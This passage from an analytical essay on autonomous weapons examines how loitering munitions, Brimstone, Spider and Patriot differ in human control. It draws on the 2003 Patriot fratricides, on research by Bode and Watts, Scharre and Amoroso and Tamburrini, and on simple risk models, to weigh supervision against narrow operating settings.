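| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | At least 2.7 hours |
| What the operator chooses | A particular radar | A kind of radar and an area |

The Harpy's military advantage is its long flight. An air-defence crew that sees a HARM coming can turn off its radar for five minutes, but to be safe from a Harpy it may have to leave the radar off for hours, which makes the battery of little use during that time.

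At launch, the Harpy's operator knows which transmissions will attract it, where it will search and roughly how long it can stay in the air. The operator may also have good intelligence that enemy radars are in the area. But when the Harpy dives, the operator doesn't know which radar it has found, exactly where that radar is, or whether it is in an empty field or next to a block of flats. A HARM pilot may not know what is next to the radar either, but the pilot chose that radar and could have asked about its surroundings before firing.

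The operator's information becomes much less reliable the longer the weapon is in the air. Suppose radars fitting the profile switch on at random in the area, on average once an hour. The chance that a new one appears during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), which is about 7 per cent for a HARM's flight and 93 per cent for a Harpy's. The Harpy is designed to find such radars, so its users count on new ones appearing.

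The classification therefore depends on how long and how widely a weapon can search, not on its sensor. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a loitering munition's seeker may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and that both may recognize only a general class of target. But they argue that a homing missile has so little time and so narrow a view that it is useless unless somebody fires it at a known target, so its operator has to select one. A loitering munition such as the Harpy can find a target that nobody knew about, so its operator needs to select only a class of target.

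A homing missile isn't always useless when its operators don't know exactly where the target is. A bearing-only Harpoon can find a ship whose range the crew doesn't know, and the anti-ship Tomahawk searched for its target after a long flight. Homing missiles and loitering munitions differ by degree in how long and how wide an area they can search, and no specific number of minutes or kilometres separates them. The difference can still be very large, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, stays in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM, a homing missile.

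Some critics say that a homing missile also "selects" its target, because its seeker picks an object out of the background. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then have existed for some 70 years and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". That would make the critics' definition inconvenient, but not necessarily wrong. Scharre and Horowitz have a better argument, which is that the operator of a homing missile decides to destroy a particular radar, while the operator of an autonomous weapon decides to destroy whatever radars turn up.

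Saxon makes a similar point about the Harpy, writing that the last human decision is to launch it and that this is not a judgement about a target. He is more doubtful that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons will last, because he thinks it is becoming harder to draw.

Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, has described its products in conflicting ways. In promotional material, the company stated that the Harpy "operates autonomously" and "loiters for many hours". But in emails to Saxon in June 2015, it said that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, and that its current systems have no loitering mode. Both descriptions could be true if the company had changed what it sold, but a statement about current systems doesn't show that anyone modified the Harpys Israel had already exported to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

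A weapon that loiters isn't necessarily autonomous. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz used "loitering munition" only for weapons that find their own targets, but the term now also covers drones like the Switchblade 600, whose operator picks the target from live video. Such a drone can circle for as long as a Harpy but attacks only targets a person has chosen.

### Keeping weapons in and civilians out

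Boulanin and colleagues distinguish limits on the weapon, such as its range and operating time, from control of its surroundings, such as using it only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians away. Either kind of measure can fail while the other works. At Kafari, the mines stayed in place, but people walked up to them. In Korea, fences can keep people out of a minefield while a flood carries a mine to a beach where anyone may find it.

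Engineers can build a geographic limit into a weapon and test it before a war, and the limit works the same over friendly or enemy land. But it protects only people outside the boundary, since a missile can still hit a bus inside it. Keeping civilians out of the area protects them even from a weapon with a very crude sensor, but it requires soldiers, fences and patrols for as long as the weapon is live.

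An army can close roads and move families away from a target only on ground it holds. A force that sends Harpys over enemy territory can only try to find out before launch who is in the search area. That information has to stay accurate for hours, and it has to cover the areas around radars the force hasn't found yet.

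## Human supervision after a weapon is switched on

If an operator could watch each attack and stop the wrong ones, nobody would need to predict what a Harpy will do over hours of flight. Boulanin and colleagues count such supervision as a separate kind of control, alongside limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings. It lets people correct an earlier decision using what they have learned since.

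To change what a weapon does after it is switched on, supervisors need information that the weapon lacks, because a person who sees only what its sensor reports has little reason to disagree with it. They also need time to judge that information and a link that carries their order to the weapon before it strikes. Finally, they need the authority to refuse an attack and the readiness to use it, which is hard when a screen shows a missile coming towards them.

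### Brimstone's two modes

Britain designed Brimstone to destroy tanks in a large war, and the missile entered service on Tornado jets in 2005. Its radar seeker searched for vehicles by itself, so a crew could fire several missiles at an armoured column and leave. But in Afghanistan a lorry might be carrying insurgents or a family, and radar could not distinguish the two. When civilians were nearby, the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, made it very hard to fire a missile that found its own target.

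Britain therefore added a laser seeker, and the Royal Air Force introduced the upgraded missile in 2008. An operator in the jet or on the ground watches the target and points a laser at it, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. The operator may see things that the radar can't detect, such as children climbing into the lorry. While the missile is in the air, the operator can still move the laser spot to empty ground, if any is close enough.

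The change made attacks slower and exposed people to more danger. A missile that covers 10 kilometres at 400 metres a second is in the air for 25 seconds, and somebody has to keep the target in view until the missile hits. Cloud, dust or smoke can block the laser. One operator can mark only one target at a time, so if each shot needs the laser for 15 seconds, attacking eight vehicles takes two minutes. Eight missiles in radar mode could arrive almost together.

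Britain reserved the radar mode for suitable places. In September 2011, RAF Tornados fired a salvo of Brimstones in that mode at a group of Libyan military vehicles near the desert town of Sebha. The crews had found the vehicles beforehand, and there was much less civilian traffic to confuse with them than on an Afghan road.

### Spider's operator

The American Spider munition puts a person in charge of something very like a minefield. Soldiers set out small launchers that each hold six grenades and throw tripwires across the ground. When somebody pulls a wire, the launcher sends a radio signal to an operator, who decides whether to fire. Spider is therefore command-detonated, although it has the same kind of trigger as a victim-activated mine. An early version had a "battlefield override" that let the wires set off the grenades directly. The Army dropped this feature after campaigners objected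 that it made Spider a victim-activated mine.

To keep this control, the Army needs a soldier within radio range, awake and attentive, for as long as Spider is live. The operator also has very little time to decide. If a grenade is dangerous to about 10 metres, a person walking away at normal speed is out of reach in seven seconds, and a person running in two or three.

Spider's signal shows only that something moved a wire. An operator who can see the ground, directly or through a camera, can find out what moved it. If the operator can't see the ground and fires at every signal, Spider works like an ordinary mine with a short delay.

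Even with a poor operator, Spider has one advantage, which is that its grenades don't fire if the enemy jams the radio or the operator falls asleep. The Army loses its obstacle, but a passing villager is safe. By contrast, many air-defence weapons have an automatic mode in which they fire unless somebody stops them.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, treat this difference between approval and veto as one step on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top of the scale, people deliberate about each target before an attack. Further down, they choose a target from a computer's list, approve one the computer has selected, or have limited time to veto its attack. At the bottom, they have no part in the attack. Bode and Watts argue that approval often becomes little more than a veto when a weapon works too fast for its operators to think.

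### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

Patriot, the American air-defence system, tracks objects with radar, classifies them by how they fly and shows them as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, operators decide whether to fire, with the computer's help. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself once operators have set it to "ready".

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry into the incident. The jet had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming directly towards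 the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was likely to fire.

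The crew's friend-or-foe check largely repeated a test that the computer had already included, because Patriot treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The result was therefore not independent confirmation of the computer's classification. The Tornado didn't answer because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, though a complete loss of power would have stopped that signal too.

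People elsewhere had a much fuller picture of the air traffic, but the crew had no direct link to them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew exchanged messages with its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. When the inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", it means that the crew operating Patriot was working without its headquarters.

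Waiting would probably have saved the airmen as well, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the inquiry's words. Crew members who believed the screen also had good reason to fear for their lives, since their radar would have been the target.

Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the jet while following its self-defence rules, and that no single cause was to blame. The Register (2004) described the findings more bluntly, writing of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats from Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Bode and Watts cite an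 account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. These descriptions don't conflict, because an officer can be both fully trained and inexperienced.

Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an attack, but this crew had about a minute. That might have been enough time to ask somebody with a better view of the sky whether any British jets were coming home. The crew's main problem was that it had nobody to ask directly and nothing on the screen that contradicted the computer.

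### The F/A-18

Ten days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. This time the operators believed they were facing a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, Patriot had displayed a track for a missile that didn't exist, and a headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" for self-defense. Because the battery was in automatic mode, that step was enough to launch the missiles, which then homed in on White's jet.

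If those accounts are right, people had less control over this shot than over the one that hit the Tornado, where the missile crew at least decided to fire. The people involved in White's death may have thought they were only preparing the launchers, without realizing that a launch needed no further decision. Supervisors can't reliably prevent a launch if they don't know which action causes it.

Patriot crews had seen false tracks before. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries and saw the system display incoming missiles that "didn't exist at all in time and space" and label American aircraft as missiles. The Register quotes a witness who saw a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run in during an alarm shouting "Don't shoot!" His intervention was useful if he knew the alarm was false, but an army can't count on having a manufacturer's representative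 nearby.

The two shootings were among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board, whose report Bode and Watts quote, found that operators had followed a largely automatic procedure and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. It added that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. The board was also puzzled that nobody had properly fixed friend-or-foe identification, which had performed poorly in many training exercises.

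### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Operators have good reason to trust a system that is almost always right, and after months of correct alarms they have had little practice in recognizing a false one.

The Army made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), confidence in Patriot's automatic mode led the Army to use less experienced crews and train them less. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He argues that automation makes people's job harder, because they must notice when the computer is wrong and then take over a task they seldom perform. A review at the laboratory after the shootings criticized the Army's "blind faith in technology".

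Long periods with nothing to do make supervision harder. A crew that only watches tends to lose concentration, then has to understand a complicated situation within seconds when an alarm sounds. Bode and Watts report that poor vigilance contributed to the Patriot shootings. Telling operators to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix this, since little happens during most of a shift.

Operators can also trust a system too little. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet might. If the crew had trusted the computers' data, they would have had a strong reason not to fire. Supervisors therefore need to know how a system works and where it tends to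 fail, so that they can judge when to trust it.

### Bode and Watts on air defence

Bode and Watts examined how decades of supervising such systems had affected human control. They used manufacturers' material, government publications, research reports and press coverage to catalogue 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They recorded each system's automated functions and upgrades. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how much an operator can follow. They then studied five cases in detail: the two Patriot shootings, Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

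Many of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing. Russia's S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time.

Bode and Watts call human control of these systems "meaningless" in two senses. In some attacks, operators have neither the time nor the understanding to judge the computer's choice. Control has also come to mean less over the years, as each upgrade gave the computer a few more tasks. In their view, governments never openly agreed to this change, but using the systems has made it seem normal for a person to do little more than watch. Bode and Watts fear that this practice will undermine attempts to write a strong standard of human control into international law.

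To prevent this, Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the computer's choice and stop an attack. They consider the operators' part decisive, whereas Boulanin and colleagues want supervision combined with the other kinds of control.

The destruction of Flight 752 shows why a communications link matters. An Iranian Tor-M1 missile crew shot down the airliner hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders said that the crew had been warned of cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get permission to fire but couldn't get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and fired anyway. If this account is accurate,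 requiring permission didn't protect the passengers because the operator didn't treat a failed call as a refusal.

Bode and Watts describe the entries in their catalogue as indicative rather than definite, because manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do and armies keep real capabilities secret. Rules of engagement may also forbid crews from using an automatic mode that a system has.

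The choice of cases is a bigger problem for their argument. All five ended in disaster, so they can't show how often a supervisor correctly refused to fire. It is also unclear whether automation caused all of them. The *Vincennes* crew erred partly because it disregarded its computer. Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably using manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to mistake one for the other.

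Bode and Watts's history also makes older weapons look better controlled than they were. They write that anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War kept meaningful control because they tracked aircraft by hand. Off Sicily in July 1943, gunners who aimed by hand shot down 23 American transport aircraft during a parachute drop. Those gunners controlled their guns but lacked the information to use that control well. Bode and Watts argue convincingly that a person at the controls may be no real check, but they provide much less evidence that automation has made mistaken attacks more common.

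### Why armies defend the automatic mode

Militaries automated air defence partly because missiles can leave little time to respond. Navies recognized this danger after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. The United States developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had defences with a supervised automatic mode for attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

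The curve of the earth is much of the reason supervisors have so little time. A radar *h* metres above the sea can detect an object *k* metres above it from roughly 4.1 × (√*h* + √*k*) kilometres away. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that in a little over 90 seconds, and one travelling at 800 metres a second covers it in 35. A gun that can hit the missile only in its last two kilometres has less than seven seconds to fire at the slower missile and two and a half to fire at the faster one. If four of the faster missiles came within the gun's range together, a supervisor who needed five seconds to consider each would still be considering the first when they hit.

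Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at such speeds there was "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". Hawley, though very critical of how the Army used Patriot, agrees that people can't be directly involved in every step of stopping a ballistic missile.

Requiring extra approval before firing can make a weapon too slow to do its job. After the 2003 shootings, the Army began to require Patriot crews to get specific permission from an Air Force authority before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile would arrive before the permission did. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but largely by preventing Patriot from intercepting ballistic missiles.

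The argument from speed is strong for ballistic missiles and supersonic anti-ship missiles but weaker for aircraft, which usually give a crew more time. According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, American rules already let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles and treat slower aircraft and cruise missiles differently. But a rule that gives crews longer to consider aircraft helps only if a person or software has first identified the aircraft correctly. The Patriot crew handled the Tornado under its procedure for missiles because the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile.

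### When a supervisor adds protection

A supervisor who can veto attacks will prevent some mistakes and make others. Suppose a supervisor stops half of all false alarms but also wrongly stops 5 per cent of attacks on real missiles. If 18 per cent of alarms are false, the supervisor prevents 90 mistaken shots in every 1,000 alarms and lets through 41 missiles. Friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in 2003, which isn't a false-alarm rate but gives an idea of what a bad one looks like. In a massed missile attack, perhaps only one alarm in 1,000 is false. The same supervisor would then have an even chance of preventing one mistake and would let through about 50 missiles.

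A supervisor is most useful when false alarms are fairly common and there is time to check them against something other than the weapon's own sensor. A Brimstone operator watching a lorry through a camera is in that position, as is a Spider operator who can see the path. A Patriot crew could be too, with a good link to people who know where friendly aircraft are. Armies can also switch modes, keeping automatic fire for heavy missile attacks and requiring approval when many of their own aircraft are flying. But they would have to switch back quickly if missiles came, and people under attack may not want to take that risk.

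Human supervision is nominal when the supervisor sees only the computer's conclusion, has a few seconds to respond, and expects trouble for refusing but not for agreeing. American law has required since 1987 that ballistic missile defences use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision", but it doesn't define the phrase. Hawley writes that, in practice, an army can meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. A British minister similarly told Parliament in 2014 that even Phalanx needs a person to authorize it to fire. Switching on its automatic mode before any missile appears could count as authorization, although the person who does so has not judged any particular target.

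Armies could measure whether their supervisors make a difference by putting false tracks on crews' screens during exercises, without warning. They could then count how many false tracks the crews refuse to attack and how many real tracks they miss while checking. A crew that approves nearly every false track adds almost no protection, even if the rules give it the final decision.

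## Why a narrower setting can need less supervision

Supervision takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that running unmanned vehicles safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. By that rule, a single armed drone needs three people, and a hundred drones need 201. Radio links can also fail, and a weapon that waits for approval may lose its target. So armies have good reasons to look for attacks they can safely leave unsupervised.

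The usual argument for less supervision in a narrower setting is that a supervisor is there to handle what planners didn't foresee, such as a ferry changing course or a sensor mistaking a tractor for a tank. Planners can deal beforehand with anything they do foresee, by changing the weapon's settings, moving the attack or cancelling it. If a weapon can act only in a small area, for a short time and against objects that few civilians own, fewer unforeseen things can happen. The supervisor then has fewer mistakes to catch, and people can make nearly all the necessary judgements in advance.

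In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes control of an autonomous machine as the ability to predict what it will do where it is used, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does fail. Users can't correct a heat-seeking missile in flight, so they depend entirely on prediction, which is easier in a narrow setting. Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled conditions.

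The Dutch government has applied similar reasoning much more broadly. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) describe its "wider loop" approach, which holds that commanders exercise enough control by planning an attack that the weapon may then act alone. They accept that this has some merit for targets that planners have already located. It helps much less with targets the weapon finds by itself, because the planners' judgement then depends on how well they predicted what the weapon would encounter.

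### A model of exposure

A simple model shows how much the setting can matter. Its figures are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. For a weapon that searches an area:

expected wrong attacks = non-targets per square kilometre × square kilometres searched × chance that the weapon accepts each one

Suppose a missile searches 20 square kilometres of sea where there is an average of one other ship per 100 square kilometres. If its seeker mistakes 20 per cent of the other ships it detects for its target, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.04 per search, or one in every 25 searches. If the missile searches 200 square kilometres, the number rises to 0.4. Reducing the seeker's error rate to 2 per cent would bring it back to 0.04, so a tenfold improvement in recognition only offsets a tenfold larger area. The area a moving ship could be in grows with the square of the time since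 the last sighting, so a little over three times as long is enough to cancel that improvement.

Now add a supervisor who stops half of the wrong attacks:

| Area searched | Other ships accepted | Wrong attacks per search, unsupervised | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 20% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 200 km² | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 200 km² | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With the poorer seeker, the supervisor prevents ten times as many wrong attacks in the large area as in the small one, but the supervised search of the large area is still five times as dangerous as the unsupervised search of the small one. To make them equally safe, the supervisor would have to stop 90 per cent of the wrong attacks in the large area, which would be hard, judging by the Patriot shootings. Supervision still halves the risk in the small area. A supervisor is less valuable in a narrow setting, but whether one is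 still worth having there is a separate judgement.

The model slightly overstates the danger from a missile that can hit only one ship. In the large area, if other ships are scattered at random and the missile doesn't find its proper target first, the chance that it accepts at least one of them as a target is about 33 per cent (1 − *e*^(−0.4)). A drone carrying several missiles could attack more than one ship.

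The longer a mine stays active, the more likely it is to harm a civilian, just as a searching missile is more likely to hit the wrong target when it searches a larger area. Suppose civilians walk along a mined path once every 50 days on average, and any of them would set off the mine. If nobody else sets it off first, the chance of a civilian victim is 1 − *e*^(−rate × time). That is about 0.3 per cent in four hours, 26 per cent in 15 days and nearly 100 per cent in ten years. Four hours and 15 days are two of the timer settings on American mines.

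But a shorter time also makes the mine less likely to hit a soldier. If soldiers came along the path at random and as often as civilians, half the victims would be civilians whatever the timer setting. A short timer reduces that share only if somebody knows when the soldiers are coming. If a scout reports an even chance that an enemy patrol will use the path in the next four hours, the mine is over 100 times more likely to hit the patrol than a civilian. Similarly, searching a smaller area of sea helps most when the crew has good reason to think the enemy ship is in it.

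### Damage before anyone can stop it

The model describes a weapon whose error rate is known. Scharre is more concerned with the damage potential of a weapon that has begun to fail, meaning the harm it could do before somebody corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the warhead, what is nearby, how long people take to intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can go.

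He compares four weapons that could all use the same faulty radar-homing seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile endangers only objects in its acquisition basket, and only for a short time. A Harpy can search for hours but can destroy only one wrong object. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and return to base. One sends its operators data on each radar, perhaps with a picture, and waits for approval before attacking. The other attacks without approval, and could roam thousands of miles and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

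Suppose the second drone carries eight missiles and attacks a wrong object every two minutes. It will make about five wrong attacks if its operators need ten minutes to notice and stop it, and eight if they have no link to it. An operator who approves each target might also be fooled the first time, but could then refuse the rest. Scharre wants a person involved to limit the damage when a failure happens, and doesn't expect that person to prevent every failure.

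When a weapon flies only once, crews can limit the damage from a fault by launching one at a time and checking the result. If a crew fires one Harpy, learns that it hit the wrong radar and fires no more, the fault has caused one wrong attack. But if the crew launches 20 together, it may be unable to recall any of them when the first report arrives.

A weapon can also do great damage by attacking exactly what its designers intended. Scharre points out that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the Harpy can't come back. But a drone that returns to base could patrol a border during a crisis. If it correctly identified and destroyed an enemy radar there, it might start a war that nobody had decided to fight. Better target recognition wouldn't prevent this, so somebody has to decide that fighting has begun before the drone can attack.

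### The same fault in a thousand weapons

The number of weapons matters too, because weapons of one type usually run the same software and so can share a fault. Suppose an army uses 1,000 of them in an operation, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it attack a wrong object. If the faults are independent, as when a few weapons have a badly made part, about ten weapons will attack a wrong object, and the chance of more than 20 doing so is less than 1 in 500. If all the weapons share one fault, and it has a 1 per cent chance of taking effect, there is a 99 per cent chance of no wrong attacks and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect about ten wrong attacks in each operation or a small chance of 1,000 at once.

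Tests are also much better at finding independent faults than shared ones. If each weapon had a separate 1 per cent chance of failing, 300 test firings would reveal at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. But a shared fault might appear only in conditions that the testers didn't include, and then even 300,000 firings wouldn't reveal it. Scharre gives the example of the American F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when eight of the jets lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but testing hadn't revealed what the software would do there.

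Scharre contrasts such failures with human error. He argues that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. This fairly describes individual lapses, but people also learn the same mistakes from shared instructors and maps. For example, the US Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the system, which gave them something close to a shared fault.

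A narrow setting can limit the harm from some shared faults but not others. Suppose each of the 1,000 weapons is a missile with a search box that contains no civilians. A fault that made the missiles accept any vehicle as a tank would harm no civilians. But if the fault were in the navigation software, all 1,000 might leave their boxes. A limit that depends on software can fail in every weapon at once, but a software failure does not change whether a stretch of sea is empty. Armies can also use a few weapons at a time and check the results before using more, although they lose some of the surprise of a mass attack.

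### Small settings that are hard to predict

The chance that a weapon accepts a wrong object changes with the setting, although the model treats it as fixed. A seeker that accepts 2 per cent of other ships in open water might accept 20 per cent near a coast, where land and small boats confuse its radar picture. If there are also five times as many ships near the coast, the expected number of wrong attacks in 20 square kilometres rises from 0.004 to 0.2, a 50-fold increase with the same missile and the same area. An error rate from one setting may therefore be of very little use in another.

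An area's size is also a poor guide to how much people can foresee. Predicting who will be in a small market square in ten minutes is much harder than predicting who will be in a large patch of mid-ocean. Boulanin and colleagues consider how predictable the surroundings are, how well users can observe them, whether users can control who enters, and whether an enemy is likely to interfere.

Enemy interference undermines the model because enemies don't act at random. If they learn what a weapon responds to, they can set out decoys, or operate a real radar beside a hospital in the hope of deterring an attack. Scharre calls exploiting a system's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". This is a problem for the argument from narrow settings, because a simple weapon that its users can easily predict may also be easy for the enemy to predict.

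The setting can also change after people have finished planning. Suppose engineers correctly estimate that the mined path has one civilian passage in 50 days and set a 15-day timer, but two days later a ceasefire brings families home and the number rises to four a day. The chance of a civilian victim in the next 24 hours is now 98 per cent. A sentry would notice the change on the first morning, but the mine's timer would keep running as before. A planner therefore needs to estimate both the normal traffic and the chance of such a change before the weapon expires.

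The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if they gave a certain order and wouldn't happen otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders would have to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind, and that this confidence falls as the battlefield becomes more crowded and changeable. A newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, long enough for an enemy to move a mobile radar from empty land to the edge of a school.

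### Why a low risk may not be enough

Even a reliable estimate of wrong attacks would leave out how many people each attack might kill. If everyone on board dies, an expected 0.04 wrong attacks means an average of 0.08 deaths when the other ships are fishing boats with crews of two, and 20 deaths when they are ferries carrying 500 people each.

An estimate of deaths also wouldn't settle whether an attack was lawful. Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can reduce proportionality to a calculation. Statistics can inform a commander's judgement but can't replace it. The duty to take precautions applies even when the risk is low. If a crew could check the sea with an aircraft already overhead, a 4 per cent risk of hitting the wrong ship would be a poor reason not to.

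People also disagree about when an attack begins, which affects how far ahead a commander has to look. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in its area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. Others think it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the first view is right, engineers who lay a mine have to consider the harm it might do over its whole active life. For a mine without a timer, that could mean predicting who will use a path decades later.

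A low risk of an unlawful attack also doesn't settle who is responsible if one occurs. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that a commander could claim the weapon had behaved unexpectedly, while its designers and testers could each say they played only a limited part. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where conditions made the attack permissible, and that a commander who used it anywhere else would be responsible for doing so.

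Burri's reply is convincing if the commander can know the conditions, as in a brief search of empty ocean, but much less so for a nine-hour search over land. Some careful commanders would still cause deaths for which nobody deserved punishment, though this can also happen with artillery. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that state compensation could make up for a lack of criminal responsibility, because trials condemn individuals' wrongdoing in a way that payments don't.

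No reduction in risk would satisfy some critics. The UN Secretary-General said in 2019 that machines with the power to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". One objection is that such weapons reduce people to data. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that soldiers can show mercy to enemies they could lawfully kill. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its profile removes that possibility, unless a supervisor has time to step in.

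The complaint that a robot shows disrespect when it attacks an enemy soldier is mainly about the people who send it. Burri sees no disrespect and compares the robot to a lion hunting its prey, but nobody sends the lion. The philosopher Robert Sparrow puts the objection better when he says that, in a sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack only missiles, rockets or drones with nobody on board. It has much less force against the missile crew that chose to attack a particular frigate.

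### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to answer these objections without banning every weapon that can attack by itself. They want human control to catch errors that a weapon's own safeguards miss, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a person makes decisions that affect people's lives. They doubt that a single level of control could do this for every weapon. A supervisor with a veto may be enough for a defence against incoming shells, but would have only nominal control over a very fast offensive weapon.

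Their solution is a strict default. A person must choose each target, though a computer may suggest a list, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception would take the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level of control. In an earlier paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they specify that exceptions should cover specific types and models of weapon. They suggest these levels:

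| Use of the weapon | Least human control |
|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | A person chooses the target |
| Planned attack on a target that people have already located | A person approves the computer's choice |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | A person approves the computer's choice |
| Defence against incoming missiles and shells only | A person supervises and can veto |

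They treat loitering, machine learning and swarming (many weapons coordinating with one another) as reasons for stricter control, because each can make a weapon harder to predict. They rule out attacks with no human involvement after activation, unless the limits on space and time are so strict that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini require a person to approve each attack even in deserts and on the high seas, because somebody in the target area may be wounded or surrendering. With no civilians present, the model would predict no civilian victims, so their rule is meant to do more than reduce civilian deaths.

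Most fire-and-forget missiles meet the paper's strictest standard because a person has chosen the target before launch. So does a salvo at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The paper would not make an exception for Brimstone missiles that search a box for targets, although it calls this a borderline case. The operator may be sure that the box contains valid targets, but the missile appears to decide which objects to attack.

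To support this, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Britain's decision to add laser guidance for Afghanistan. But by their own reasoning about the line of tanks, people chose the targets in Libya, because RAF crews had found the vehicles before attacking them in search mode. Brimstone's history therefore supports judging each use of a missile more than it supports excluding one of its modes.

A strict default has a practical advantage over relying on a commander's estimate of risk, because states could settle the exceptions before anyone is under pressure. A commander who badly wants to fire may underestimate the number of civilians nearby. But someone must still decide on the day whether a desert is empty. A rule based on a weapon's purpose can also fail to account for what the weapon will hit. An exception for missile defence would have covered the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado, until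 its computer misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

### Judging each combination

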